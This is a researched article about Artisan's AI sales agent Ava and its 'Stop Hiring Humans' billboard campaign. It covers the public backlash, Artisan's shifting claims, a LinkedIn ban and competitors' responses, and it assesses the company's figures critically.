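# Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" banner over San Francisco and the campaign behind it

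## Artisan, its product and the sales job it automates

On 29 April 2026 a plane circled over San Francisco towing a banner that read "Stop Hiring Humans". According to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Campaign Returns to San Francisco* (2026), the advertiser was Artisan, a San Francisco startup that sells AI software for outbound sales, which means contacting potential customers who never asked to hear from the seller. Artisan first put the slogan on Bay Area billboards in late 2024.

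Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, Artisan's chief executive, has called those billboards deliberate ragebait, meaning material made to anger people so that they share it, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported. Ragebait brings the advertiser earned media, which is unpaid publicity such as news reports and reposts. Advertisers measure reach in impressions. One impression is one display of an advertisement or post to one viewer, so a commuter who passes the same billboard twice a day for a working month accounts for about forty.

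Carmichael-Jack and Sam Stallings, a former product manager at IBM, founded Artisan in 2023. The company went through the winter 2024 batch of Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches young companies in groups. Y Combinator's company profile, *Artisan*, lists a staff of 50 and offices in San Francisco and New York.

Published totals for the money Artisan has raised range from about $36 million to $46.9 million, and much of the gap looks like double counting. In 2024 Artisan announced a $7.3 million seed round led by Oliver Jung, an early Airbnb investor. It later announced an $11.5 million seed round in nearly the same words, with the same lead investor and terms. These were almost certainly a single round that stayed open and grew to $11.5 million. In April 2025 the investment firm Glade Brook Capital led a $25 million Series A, which brought the total to $36.5 million, in line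 with the $36 million Artisan now gives. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists $46.9 million over six rounds but itemises only the last two, which leaves $10.4 million for the other four. The site may have counted the $7.3 million as a separate round, which would leave $3.1 million, a plausible sum for the small investments a startup collects before its seed round. This explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic, and about $36 million is the safer total.

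Y Combinator's 2026 job advert *Product Designer* puts Artisan's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at more than $9 million.

### What a BDR does all day

Artisan set out to automate the job of the business development representative (BDR), a junior salesperson who finds prospects and books meetings for senior sellers, called account executives. Many firms call the same job sales development representative (SDR).

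For *SDR Models, Motions, & Metrics*, Bertuzzi (2025) surveyed 351 companies that sell to other businesses, most of them North American software firms. The median rep does 112 activities a day: 44 by phone, 41 by email, 19 on LinkedIn and 8 by text or other means. About four of those lead to a proper conversation. Some of the phone calls are cold calls, made to people who have had no earlier contact with the seller. The median quota is ten meetings a month, and median pay is $80,000 for a rep who hits the target, with $55,000 of it fixed. Only 60% of reps hit the target, the lowest share since the survey began in 2007.

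These counts leave out the preparation. In *How Anthropic's business development team uses Claude to run inbound and outbound*, Albert (2026) recalls that early in his career, account executives handed him lists of hundreds of companies. He had to research each one, work out whom to contact, find an address and write a message.

Carmichael-Jack's case for automation leans heavily on how bad the job is. Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, puts average tenure at around 14 months and names burnout as the top reason people leave. The tenure figure looks low. Bertuzzi found 1.9 years, and a 2026 survey of 574 sales development leaders, which Boomerang's *SDR Productivity Benchmarks 2026* cites, found 19.8 months. Bertuzzi also breaks down the 40% of reps who left the post in 2024 at the median company: 16 points were promotions, 13 were dismissals and 11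 were resignations. So quitting, from burnout or anything else, was the smallest of the three. (Managers filled in that survey, and Bertuzzi warns that firms with attentive sales leadership are over-represented, so the true picture may be somewhat worse.)

### From contact list to booked meeting

Ava, Artisan's main product, is software that does much of a BDR's written work. Artisan markets it as an "AI employee". A customer describes the kind of buyer it wants, which sales teams call the ideal customer profile, and Ava then searches a contact database for matches. Artisan's *Meet Ava, the only autonomous BDR* puts that database at more than 300 million business contacts. Customers can also import names from their customer relationship management (CRM) system, where they record contacts and deals. Do-not-contact lists from the same system are meant to stop Ava from contacting existing customers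 and people involved in live deals.

The software then does research. It fills in missing addresses and phone numbers from more than twenty data sources and looks for "intent signals", events that make a purchase more likely, such as a funding round, a new executive or a change in the software a company uses. A signal can also trigger outreach automatically.

A language model turns this material into an email. Artisan claims that every email is unique and that none is built from a template. The customer can set the tone and length, ban phrases and add coaching notes for each step of a sequence. Ava sends the email from the mailbox of one of the customer's own salespeople, as Artisan's *Outbound on every account you own* explains, so the recipient sees a message from a named person at a real company.

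Sending a lot of email is technically difficult because mail providers push suspected bulk mail into the spam folder. Ava therefore limits how much each mailbox sends and tests addresses before using them. SaaStr, an events and media business for software founders and one of Artisan's best-known customers, had to wait two to three weeks while its mailboxes "warmed up". Ava also follows up with people who don't reply, and it keeps testing subject lines, wording and send times so that it can use more of what gets replies.

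When a prospect replies, Ava answers questions and objections and, if the prospect is willing, books a meeting with a salesperson. The customer's escalation rules determine which replies go to a person instead. Ava queues prospects for human reps to phone but does not make calls itself.

In its $11.5 million seed announcement, Artisan said Ava automated 80% of a BDR's role. But phone contacts make up 44 of the 112 daily activities in Bertuzzi's survey, or 39%, and Ava makes none of them. The 80% might still hold by hours worked, since the activity counts leave out list-building and research, but Artisan did not explain how it calculated the number.

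SaaStr's experience gives the clearest picture of how much human work remains. Amelia Lerutte, the SaaStr executive who ran its agents, spent three to four hours a week preparing contact lists for the Artisan agents, two to three reviewing performance and adjusting the training, one to two checking draft replies to valuable prospects, and up to an hour routing responses. The total was six and a half to ten hours, roughly a working day, and response rates dipped in weeks when she had less time. She concluded that the AI "isn't truly autonomous". This account is more credible because SaaStr is friendly to Artisan, which quotes SaaStr's founder in its marketing, yet the account contradicts Artisan's sales pitch.

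Over six months, SaaStr's outbound agents, mostly Artisan's, sent 19,847 messages and got a 6.7% response rate, with about 4% positive. SaaStr compares this with an industry average of around 3%, but the comparison favors the software because about 90% of the contacts came from SaaStr's own database, and many had attended or sponsored its events. In an earlier post, SaaStr reported that its truly cold campaign did worst.

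### Levels of autonomy and Ava 2.0

Artisan grades its software on its own five-level scale. At Level 1, the software follows specific instructions and a person reviews its output. Artisan dates that version of Ava to February 2023. Level 2 arrived in April 2024 and allowed Ava to write and send emails without prior human review. Level 3 would run multi-step campaigns and adapt them as they progress. A Level 5 Artisan would outperform people at every hard and soft skill of a given job. The funding announcements that describe the scale do not define Level 4.

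Carmichael-Jack's accounts differ on how much Ava automated after an email went out. *Artisan Raises $25M Series A* (Carmichael-Jack, 2025) said that Ava found leads, wrote to them and booked meetings, "all automatically". A year later, *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026) said that with the old version, a human still reviewed every reply, booked every meeting and managed campaign performance by hand.

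The two descriptions cannot both be right. The later one is probably more accurate for most customers, and it fits Artisan's case study of SaaStr, in which staff take over once a prospect sounds interested. But a company launching version two has a motive to criticize version one, and SaaStr was already letting its outbound agent sell event tickets under $1,000 with no human review.

Artisan released Ava 2.0 on 26 May 2026, four weeks after the banner flight. So the version on sale during the flight was an earlier one, which Artisan later said left replies and bookings to people.

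Ava 2.0 is a rebuild. Its main change is that Ava can carry a conversation from first email to booked meeting, with optional approval at every stage. Artisan also added a phone dialer for human reps, a chat interface for running campaigns, a wider set of buying signals and a machine-learning model that ranks prospects. It moved to pricing by credits. Carmichael-Jack's announcement doesn't assign Ava 2.0 a level, but the product resembles the Level 3 he had outlined the year before. Artisan planned to move existing customers over in stages during 2026.

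It is unclear how many customers use the approval gates. Artisan describes Ava as fully autonomous by default, but also says that most teams start with approvals switched on and drop them later. MarketBetter, another vendor, cites an Artisan figure that over 90% of customers run Ava fully autonomously. By contrast, Albert and his colleagues on Anthropic's business development team have the company's model Claude research accounts and draft emails, but their rule is that a person must be involved in every send.

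### Invented facts

Early Ava emails were full of hallucinations, the fluent but baseless statements that language models sometimes produce. AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn’t Hire Humans*, which draws on a 2025 TechCrunch interview with Carmichael-Jack, quotes him as saying "I just cringe in pain" about the pitches from Artisan's Y Combinator days. The company then worked with Anthropic on a much more rigid prompting system that used structured information from each client. Carmichael-Jack said this left "no room for hallucination", and Artisan put the remaining rate at one email in 10,000.

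At that rate, a customer sending 50,000 emails can expect five to contain something invented. If the errors were independent, the chance of sending all 50,000 without one would be under 1%. But they may well cluster, since a model that misreads one product page can repeat the mistake across a whole campaign. At SaaStr's pace of about 3,000 emails a month, the five errors would be spread over nearly a year and a half. Artisan's customers had sent more than a million emails by the time of SaaStr's 2026 conference, and the same rate gives about a hundred with invented content.

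Five bad emails in 50,000 would be a good record, and a human rep might make mistakes, such as pasting in the wrong company name, more often. But Artisan is the only source for the figure. AIM Research doesn't explain what counted as a hallucination or who counted them, and there seems to be no outside test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, someone would have to check about 30,000 emails, more than SaaStr sent in six months, and find no factual errors. SaaStr advises reading a sample of sent mail for 30 to 45 minutes a day, which will catch a bad tone or a wrong offer but is a poor way to measure errors this rare.

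There is little newer evidence. A software review site run by the research firm Gartner has only one review of Ava, a one-star review from June 2025. The reviewer called the messages "disjointed, robotic" and unlike anything the team had put into the tool, and cancelled after a month. The complaint was about the quality of the messages rather than made-up facts. Ava 2.0 has since replaced the system that the 2025 figure described. A made-up price or feature matters a little more with Ava 2.0, because its unsupervised replies reach people who are already thinking of buying.

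### From "no human input" to "teammate"

During its first billboard campaign, Artisan claimed that Ava worked with no human input and cost 96% less than hiring a person for the same job. PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’* (2024) and TechSpot both repeated these claims. The first was true only of writing and sending at most, as Carmichael-Jack conceded when he later described the old version.

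The second can be tested roughly. At Bertuzzi's median pay of $80,000, a 96% saving would put Ava at $3,200 a year, but SaaStr advised buyers to budget $50,000 to $100,000 or more a year for each AI sales platform. Artisan's own case study of Chain of Events, a conference organiser, also implies a much higher price. It reports more than $700,000 of ARR in six months at 20 times the investment, which implies that the customer spent about $35,000. One BDR would have earned $40,000 in that time, so the saving is large only if the software did the work of several people. The case study credits it with the work of five, which would mean a saving of about 82% if the $35,000 covered the same six months. Prices may have dropped since, as MarketBetter reports a tenfold cut in 2026. On its product page, Artisan now promises only "a fraction of one BDR's salary".

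By 2026 the pitch had softened. In his launch announcement for Ava 2.0, Carmichael-Jack says the software replaces reps' "busywork" but not the reps themselves, and the job advert calls Ava "a teammate". Artisan's 2024 seed announcement had already described AI employees and humans collaborating, and its 2025 announcement called the AI employees "autonomous team members", though the same passage described them as fully taking over specific jobs.

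Carmichael-Jack now writes that customers' sales teams grow after they adopt Ava. Artisan's showcase customers don't fit this claim well. The Chain of Events page lists "5 human BDRs" as "replaced by one AI BDR", but the text beneath describes a company that wanted to avoid hiring a team, so those five jobs may never have existed. SaaStr, a stronger counterexample, went from more than ten people in sales to 1.2, alongside more than 20 AI agents from various vendors, and reported the same net productivity. It had paid for its first agents by not replacing two SDRs who left.

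Artisan has also changed which sales work it gives to software. *The AI sales org chart* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026) assigns repetitive work to software and leaves judgment and trust to humans, and Carmichael-Jack's billboard essay describes account executives spending their time on discovery calls and relationships. However, Artisan's Y Combinator profile lists a newer product, Aria, as an "AI account executive" that gives product demonstrations and handles objections.

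## The first "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards, 2024

Artisan's first slogans were mild ones such as "Be more productive" and "Upskill with AI", and hardly anyone noticed them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. The company later dismissed this style as "vanilla" in a blog post. IBTimes' *'Stop Hiring Humans'* quotes Carmichael-Jack's reasoning from the same post: "If we made the billboards as safe as everyone else's, nobody would care."

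Carmichael-Jack had a commercial reason to want attention. In Skokleska's *Dystopian Marketing or Bold Innovation?*, he explains that new AI sales products were appearing every week and that Artisan was using its brand "as a moat", which competitors could not copy as easily as software. He wanted people to think of Artisan when they heard the words "AI employee". The team brainstormed for days before settling on "Stop hiring humans". Carmichael-Jack was 23 and had founded a branding agency called Burst Digital before Artisan, the British news site BusinessCloud reported.

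San Francisco was full of technology billboards by then, and many baffle people outside the industry. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) gives "Agents don't work without evals" as an example. Louise Mozingo, who runs the urban design program at the University of California, Berkeley, told the broadcaster that she had "absolutely no idea" what such signs were advertising. Anyone with a job can understand "Stop Hiring Humans", which gave many more people a reason to photograph it and complain about it.

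### Where and when the ads appeared

The first ads almost certainly went up in October 2024, though published launch dates differ by about two months. IBTimes UK dates the launch to October, and Artisan credits the campaign with strong sales in October and November. Creative Bloq's *'Anti-human' pro-AI billboards spark public outrage (but that's the point)* includes a post on X from 9 November with a picture and the words "Hire Artisans", one of the campaign's lines. *Does Rage Bait Work in OOH?*, Larkins's article for the outdoor advertising trade, gives 5 December, which is too late. A larger batch may have appeared then, but that is a guess.

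The fullest account of the order of events is in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. According to its *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026), Artisan's first posters got no response, and neither did a billboard near the airport on Highway 101, the freeway between the city and Silicon Valley. It says Artisan then bought space on fifty downtown bus shelters, switched to ruder slogans and finally got a reaction. The article was published nearly two years after the events and names no source for this account. One detail fits the early local coverage, as Gazetteer SF's *Tech company Artisan is really leaning in* describes a bus shelter ad with one of the ruder slogans, about hangovers.

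Artisan also sponsored a booth at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference in San Francisco that October. Lessie AI's *Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboard* claims the company timed its first billboard to coincide with the event. Lessie AI sells a competing product and cites no source, though the timing is plausible.

The campaign's best-known Reddit post was a photograph of the booth, which Artisan uploaded with the caption "Hired humans telling you to stop hiring humans". It collected 35,000 upvotes before moderators learned that Artisan was behind it and removed it, according to Startups Magazine's *Clickbait “stop hiring humans” marketing campaign made Artisan go viral*. The magazine describes the post as Artisan doubling down on an existing controversy, but Il Foglio reports that the public ignored everything before the bus shelter ads. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless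 Artisan posted the photograph some weeks after the conference, and neither dates the post.

The booth and the first billboards most likely appeared in October, followed by the bus shelters in November or early December and wide news coverage in December. An X account that posts about AI risk gathered pictures of the billboards in a thread on 12 December. That month Carmichael-Jack gave an interview to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, and other outlets reused his quotes from it for weeks. PetaPixel reported that by then the ads covered the sides of buildings and billboards above freeways as well as bus shelters.

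### Ava and the companion slogans

One ad in SoMa, a central district with many technology offices, read "Stop Hiring Humans" and "Interview Ava, the AI BDR". A photograph in PetaPixel shows a version with a phone number. The ad didn't define "BDR", and Gazetteer SF's reporter had to guess what it meant.

Many of the ads pictured Ava as a young woman, in an image Artisan generated with AI. Gazetteer SF's *Let them eat cake* calls her "uncannily symmetrical" and mentions lasers shooting from her eyes. Photographs of the ads contradict Skokleska's claim that they deliberately had no imagery. Carmichael-Jack told SFGATE that it made sense to "humanize her" because people still want to work with humans, even though the slogan was "Stop Hiring Humans".

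The companion lines used "Artisans", the company's name for its AI employees. Several played on managers' complaints about staff, with promises that Artisans "won't come into work hungover", that they "won't complain about work-life balance", and that their Zoom cameras "will never 'not be working' today". Il Foglio also reports a line about working 70 hours a week. Blunter ads read "the era of AI employees is here" and "Hire Artisans, not humans". A version of the latter began "Hirre", a deliberate misspelling that Larkins explains as an imitation of human error. Only Lessie AI lists "Humans Are So 2023".

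### How the ads were meant to spread

Gizmodo pointed out at the time that nearly everyone who saw the billboards was human, and that most humans like having a job. It concluded that Artisan wanted to make people mad to get headlines.

When the ads reached New York in 2025, Carmichael-Jack told the *New York Post* that the main target was "not actually the people who see it from the street", according to The Post Millennial's *'Stop hiring humans'*. He said it mattered more that people took pictures of the ads and shared them. "When we say something controversial, everyone engages," he added.

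Under the plan, Artisan pays for a fairly small number of physical ads, and passers-by post photos of them with angry comments. Other users join in, which spreads the photos beyond San Francisco. Reporters then write about the anger, and their articles name the company and explain its product, something the ads barely did. Some readers search for Artisan, and a few who run sales teams ask for a demonstration.

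Very few of the people who see the ads need to be buyers. If a picture of one reached a million people, and one in ten thousand of them bought software for a sales team, Artisan would have a hundred possible customers. Angering the other 999,900 would lose it few sales, because they were never going to buy. Startups Magazine defends Artisan in much the same way, saying that the company was targeting large businesses that wanted more output, not workers who feared for their jobs. A weakness of this argument is that some of the buyers' colleagues will have seen the ads too.

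Artisan helped spread the early pictures of the billboards by posting and reposting them on about 20 Reddit forums, and by its own account they went viral every time. "Each time the campaign got attention, we amplified it instead of retreating," Carmichael-Jack wrote on the company blog, as quoted by Larkins. The booth photograph worked partly because Reddit users didn't know who had posted it. Its 35,000 upvotes are decent evidence that people reacted strongly to the message, but little evidence of how far the pictures would have spread without Artisan's promotion. If Il Foglio is right that the first billboards flopped, the later success could have come from the Reddit posts, the busier locations or the ruder slogans. Artisan seems to have changed all of these within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

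The news coverage is easy to verify, although Artisan's supporters sometimes inflate it. Startups Magazine lists CBS and Fox among the outlets that covered the campaign, whereas Skokleska says only that they asked for interviews. The evidence for the campaign's effect on searches and sales comes from Artisan alone. The company reported 197% growth in searches for its name, nearly tripling them, and Carmichael-Jack spoke of thousands of sales meetings and more than $2 million in new annual recurring revenue. The search figure came without a starting number or a time period, and a young company can triple a small number of searches fairly easily.

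Carmichael-Jack's best-known admission that the campaign was ragebait came in an April 2025 interview with the *San Francisco Standard*, but BusinessCloud had printed his statement that "the goal of the campaign was always to rage bait" earlier that year. In the *Standard* interview, he also described strangers repeating the slogan to him when he mentioned his company. "Everyone knows us," he said, in a passage quoted in Certain Sound's blog post *Silicon Valley Hates You*. The abandoned mild slogans, the deliberate misspelling and the Reddit posts all support his claim that the provocation was planned, though founders often say this afterwards about a lucky success.

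### Anger and death threats

Much of the anger was on Reddit. PetaPixel cites a thread titled "Human-designed billboard wants people to stop hiring humans…", and another appeared in a forum for fans of cyberpunk, a dystopian genre of science fiction. Creative Bloq reported that one Bluesky user compared an ad to an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, and another wanted to "scream and throw bricks at it". Landymore's *Humans Alarmed at AI Company's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboards* reports that someone smashed an Artisan poster at a bus stop and tore it down.

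The setting made the ads look worse. Landymore points to the city's housing crisis and large homeless population, and to a widely shared photograph of a bedraggled-looking man beside one of the signs. San Francisco's hotel workers were also on strike that autumn, and KQED photographed them outside the Hilton in Union Square on 22 October, the month the campaign began. The dispute was partly about the cost of health care, and one speaker on the workers' side accused the hotels of trying to "permanently reduce their labor costs". Workers picketing over pay and benefits would hardly have seen an ad for employees who never complain as a joke about sales software.

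David McGrane, who teaches advertising at the University of San Francisco, told KQED more than a year later that he remembered his students being "enraged". Many of them were starting to look for jobs, he said, and resented seeing the message displayed so publicly. McGrane himself was less shocked, and said advertisers had been getting attention "by being obnoxious" for a century.

Carmichael-Jack tried to answer critics in several "ask me anything" sessions on Reddit. Gazetteer SF reported that the first reply in one session was "Oh hi, fuck you". In another, he conceded that Artisan "just does outbound sales over LinkedIn and email", a much more modest business than the posters suggested.

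Some people sent threats through the company's website, by email and on social media, including to Carmichael-Jack's personal accounts. Skokleska's article reproduces one of the messages. BusinessCloud reported hundreds of death threats and hate mail, while Larkins and IBTimes UK both reported thousands of death threats, with IBTimes UK relying on Carmichael-Jack's account. Artisan has not published a count, and the higher figure may include abusive messages that were not death threats. The higher figure also had some publicity value for a company that was advertising how angry it had made people, which is a reason to be cautious about the total but not to doubt that the threats happened.

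Tina Sang, Artisan's chief of staff and head of growth, told Gazetteer SF that the violent comments had left everyone "a little rattled" and staff on edge for a while. According to Il Foglio, Carmichael-Jack was in Miami when the reaction came and decided not to return, saying that people in San Francisco would kill him. Lessie AI writes that the threats escalated after a gunman killed the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in early December 2024. The killing may have contributed, since it set off a wave of public hostility toward executives, but coverage of the billboards was also spreading that month and would have brought more threats anyway.

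### Could a passer-by have taken it as a joke?

In December 2024, Carmichael-Jack defended the ads to SFGATE by treating the slogan as an unpleasant truth. "They are somewhat dystopian, but so is AI," he said, adding that "the way the world works is changing". But to the *San Francisco Chronicle*, he laughed and said, "We love humans." He didn't think people should stop hiring humans, he told the newspaper, and Artisan was hiring many of them itself, as Landymore recounts. Early the next year, he also retracted part of his SFGATE statement: "I don't actually think AI is dystopian."

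In 2025, Sang agreed that the headline was deliberately provocative, but told Gazetteer SF that everyone at the company had thought it was obviously "tongue-in-cheek" and "ironic".

There is some support for an ironic reading. The line about hangovers and "Hirre" are both jokes, and a woman with lasers coming out of her eyes is an unusual way to sell business software. Natalie Fear wrote in Creative Bloq that the campaign "bordered on parody". She thought Artisan was trying to provoke people, but she didn't conclude that it disagreed with its own slogan, as an ironic reading requires.

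A passer-by had almost no reason to think the slogan wasn't meant literally. The SoMa ad told employers to stop hiring humans, then offered a replacement to interview, with a job title. Anyone who looked up the company would have found claims of "no human input" and a 96% saving, which strengthened the literal reading. The jokes didn't weaken it, because they were at human workers' expense. Unlike Artisan's staff, people waiting for a bus didn't know that the company was itself recruiting people or that Ava mostly wrote emails.

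Sang's account also fits badly with the strategy. Staff may have found the slogan funny, but ragebait works only if many people take the message seriously enough to get angry. If the irony had been obvious to the public, the slogan might have done no better than "Upskill with AI".

In his 2026 essay on the billboards, Carmichael-Jack instead writes that Artisan never meant to automate the whole BDR role, since cold calls are still a job for people, and that this was "the part the billboard didn't have room for". Lack of room is a weak excuse, because when Artisan later qualified the slogan, one version added only an asterisk and the words "For Work They Hate", according to IBTimes UK.

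## New York, softer wording and rival advertisements, 2025 to March 2026

In April 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch asked Carmichael-Jack whether he really believed that AI should replace humans. He answered, "No, which is ironic," and said the billboards had been "mostly just for attention", as quoted by AIM Research. He had already told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he didn't think people should stop hiring humans, but now he also gave the motive for the billboards. At the time, Artisan had 35 employees and was looking to hire another 22, some of them in sales, according to IBTimes UK.

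Filling every vacancy would have enlarged the staff by more than 60%. The sales vacancies look awkward for a company that sold a substitute for salespeople, though how awkward depends on the job titles, which IBTimes UK doesn't list. Ava was only supposed to do a BDR's work, so hiring account executives to close deals would have been consistent with the pitch, while hiring BDRs would not.

Artisan announced its Series A on 9 April. Carmichael-Jack's post about it ends with "We're hiring. Come join us" and "Want to hire Ava? Get in touch." The post also introduces a new chief technology officer, Ming Li, and four senior engineers from Rippling. Li had also worked at Rippling, and was a vice president at Deel before joining Artisan. Both companies sell software for employing and paying people. On April Fools' Day, Carmichael-Jack had publicly "resigned" as chief executive and claimed that an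 AI had replaced him.

### Times Square and Midtown

Around the same time, Artisan took the original slogan to New York. The Post Millennial, relaying a *New York Post* report, says only that the campaign had reached the city the month before. IBTimes covered the Times Square ad when the $25 million round was still recent news, so the ads probably went up in the spring of 2025.

One billboard read "Stop hiring humans. AI employees are here." Another said that the reader's next BDR "isn't human". Artisan also bought space at bus stops in Midtown and along the High Line, an elevated park on Manhattan's West Side. It said all of this cost less than $50,000. The ads explained the product no better than the San Francisco ones had. IBTimes described Ava as "voice-powered", but Ava was software that wrote emails and LinkedIn messages and made no phone calls.

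New Yorkers on Reddit reacted much as San Franciscans had. Under a photograph of a Times Square billboard, one user wrote "Rip them down". IBTimes UK quotes another as saying that vandalising "has never felt so right", while IBTimes quotes a user as saying that vandalism "has never felt so justifiable". These look like the same comment, which at least one of the outlets reworded. IBTimes also claims that the ad drew applause and outrage "in equal measure", but it doesn't quote anyone applauding.

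Some better-known critics also responded to the campaign. Senator Bernie Sanders replied on X with a sarcastic "Great idea" and asked how displaced workers would "survive when there are no jobs or income for them". Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University who wrote a book on the monitoring of workers, said that such campaigns "force us to confront our attitudes towards human workers". IBTimes UK printed both remarks in May 2026 without dating them, so they may belong to a later round of the campaign. Sanders took the slogan literally, and Artisan's advertising didn't answer his question about income. Admitting that the slogan was meant to get attention doesn't answer it either.

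Carmichael-Jack gave the *New York Post* his usual answer to the hiring question: "We believe in hiring humans for work that humans actually want to do." The Post Millennial counted more than two dozen Artisan vacancies on LinkedIn. The New York ads did not include his distinction between work people want to do and work they don't, but Artisan soon put a version of it on a bus stop.

### Cakes and asterisks

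Later in 2025, after the New York ads, Artisan sent personalised sheet cakes to 20 San Francisco startups. Each cake carried the AI-generated picture of Ava, this time without the lasers, and a promise that she would make outbound sales "a piece of cake". (The date is inferred from Gazetteer SF's undated article about the cakes, which mentions the anger in New York and calls the 2024 reaction "last year's backlash".)

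Tina Sang, Artisan's chief of staff, said the cakes were part of a plan to move away from ragebait while keeping the company's name in public view, not a direct response to the backlash. She called them "very friendly" and "very neutral", and said that as the company matured, it wanted to start replacing the old slogan with something "a little more human-centric".

Gazetteer SF described the result as modest buzz online, which roughly fits Carmichael-Jack's argument for the billboards, that nobody notices safe advertising. The cakes also showed that the notoriety had given Artisan little standing. Sang's team got them into startups she called "more viral and hacky", such as Delve, Exa and Pylon, and into a few more mature ones such as Brex, a financial technology company. The team had most success with founders it already knew through Y Combinator. Large companies were harder because they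 had security at the door and the team didn't know whom to address, although finding the right person at a large company is a good part of what Artisan sells.

The team wrote the LinkedIn messages to the startups themselves instead of using Ava. "Ava works better at scale," Sang explained. That is a fair answer for a list of 20, since setting up a campaign would take longer than typing the messages. But Sang was also conceding that Artisan preferred to have a person write when each recipient mattered.

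The softer billboards kept the slogan and added an asterisk. One version continued "For Work They Hate" and another "To Write Cold Emails". A photograph in an article in *Decoded* by Goenka, a marketing executive at the billboard owner Clear Channel Outdoor, shows the first version at a bus stop in Oakland. The article discusses why such advertising works "in 2025", so the ad was up by then. The cold-email version probably belongs to the same run, though Artisan could have added it later.

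"To Write Cold Emails" is a much smaller claim than the original and close to an accurate description of Ava. "For Work They Hate" is vaguer, because it leaves open who decides which work people hate, and plenty of people need the wages from a job they dislike. If Artisan set either addition in small type, as advertisers usually do with footnotes, a driver would have seen only the old slogan. The company could then benefit from the anger and still point critics to the asterisk. It is unknown whether anyone at Artisan planned this.

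Goenka groups the campaign with San Francisco's "cryptic" technology ads, which hold attention because people want to solve the puzzle. That explanation fits a billboard reading "Data says so" better than it fits Artisan's slogan, whose meaning was clear.

### Two weeks off LinkedIn

In December 2025, LinkedIn banned Artisan. According to *LinkedIn's AI paradox* (2026), an article on how the network treats AI agents, LinkedIn objected to Artisan's use of LinkedIn's name on its website and was concerned about data brokers that had used automated tools to copy the network's pages. LinkedIn let Artisan back after two weeks of negotiation and some corrective measures by the company.

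LinkedIn's two stated objections concerned a name on a website and where data came from. Neither involved the messages Ava sent, so they don't support a rumor that blamed the ban on spam from Artisan's AI agents. The rumor was easy to believe because Ava did write to people on LinkedIn as well as by email, and Artisan had spent a year making itself widely disliked.

Some commentators went further and treated the ban as a verdict on automation itself. LeadGenius' *Artisan Isn't a Warning, It's a Preview* argues that the dispute was about control, not scraping. It cites a clause in LinkedIn's terms against "bots or other unauthorized automated methods", which it interprets as a ban on simulating human behavior at scale without permission. Software that sends messages on a salesperson's behalf could well violate this clause, and LinkedIn may have had the clause in mind. But scraping was one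 of the two objections LinkedIn gave. LeadGenius sells business data, so it has some reason to prefer an explanation in which the source of the data doesn't matter.

A permanent ban would have hurt Artisan, because LinkedIn accounts for about a sixth of a median rep's daily activity in Bertuzzi's survey and Artisan advertised its own vacancies there. *LinkedIn's AI paradox* calls it contradictory for LinkedIn to promote AI in recruitment while banning companies like Artisan. The contradiction is weaker than the title suggests, at least in this case, because a company can welcome AI and still object when another business uses its name or benefits from copied data.

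### "Stop firing humans"

By late 2025, Artisan's slogan was familiar enough in San Francisco for other advertisers to build campaigns against it. David McGrane, the advertising professor whose students had been so angry, told KQED that competitors "saw the ragebait" and realised they could present their own AI as something that works well alongside people.

Abby Connect, a Las Vegas company that answers phones for small businesses such as dental practices, had launched an AI receptionist in June 2025. The software books appointments, while human receptionists still take more complicated calls, such as those from people with a toothache. Abby Connect's chief executive, Nathan Strum, saw Artisan's ads on a visit to San Francisco. "Something triggered me when I saw that," he told KQED, and he decided to run his own ads in response on the same streets.

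His answer began in October, when unsigned posters appeared around the city with lines such as "Humanity had a good run" and "I can't stay silent any longer". They directed people to Dear World, a website that published open letters about a coming collapse in white-collar work. The next ads promoted NurtureOS, an app that would monitor children through smart-home devices and "calibrate" them in real time. One read, "You're a bad parent. Let's fix that." The app didn't exist, although its web page listed a release date and a subscription price. In early December, Abby Connect revealed that it was behind both the posters and the ads, as Hoodline's *Sin City Call Center Trolls San Francisco With 'Bad Parent' Street Ads* (2025) reports. By February 2026, the company's own message, "Stop firing humans", was on bus shelters across the city.

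Gazetteer SF had covered Artisan's ads from the start. Its article *Dear Abby* calls the campaign convoluted, hypocritical and boring, and describes it as ragebait like the rest. The article objects in particular to the press release, which offered local newsrooms the chance to be first to unmask the anonymous advertiser. It predicts that other outlets will repeat Strum's lines about empathy without question.

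It is hard to dispute that the first two waves of Abby Connect's ads were ragebait. The company hid its name, frightened people about their jobs and insulted parents, all to create interest in a phone-answering service. Strum's defense was that the goal "wasn't to instill fear but to start a conversation". Carmichael-Jack had similarly described his ads in New York as "designed to start conversation". The later bus shelter ads asked for people to stop firing humans, which would enrage few readers. KQED's account covers only these later ads, which makes Abby Connect look gentler than it was.

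*The AI Billboard Wars in San Francisco* (2025), from the local culture site Broke-Ass Stuart, is kinder to the parenting ads. It accepts that they were horrifying at first glance but says anyone who read them properly would see the satire. Strum told the site he chose AI parenting because it was ridiculous but, given the cynicism of AI companies, almost believable. He expects large companies to lay people off and small businesses, which can now afford better tools, to hire them. Abby Connect also published principles for responsible AI, including that AI "should never erase people".

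Abby's AI takes over tasks that its human receptionists used to do, so each call needs less of their time. The company could keep its promise not to fire anyone and still hire fewer people as it grows, depending on how much new business the software brings in. Hiring fewer people would be closer to following Artisan's slogan than to rejecting it. Strum told the *San Francisco Standard* that the ads had produced no immediate jump in sales and that he was aiming for longer-term results.

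Nooks was a more direct rival because it also sells software that automates parts of a salesperson's job, including research on clients and follow-up emails. It bought two billboards along Highway 101. One read "AI won't take your job …" and the other read "But someone using Nooks will!" Daniel Lee, who started the company with fellow Stanford students during the pandemic, told KQED that "sales is human" and compared the software to a partner who sits beside you in a game of chess.

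KQED counts the Nooks billboards among the campaigns that push back against fears of automation, which seems generous. A salesperson who took the pair at face value would still expect to lose the job, but to a colleague with better software. Artisan's ads flattered managers who were tired of their staff, whereas Nooks flattered sales reps by inviting them to be the ones who come out ahead.

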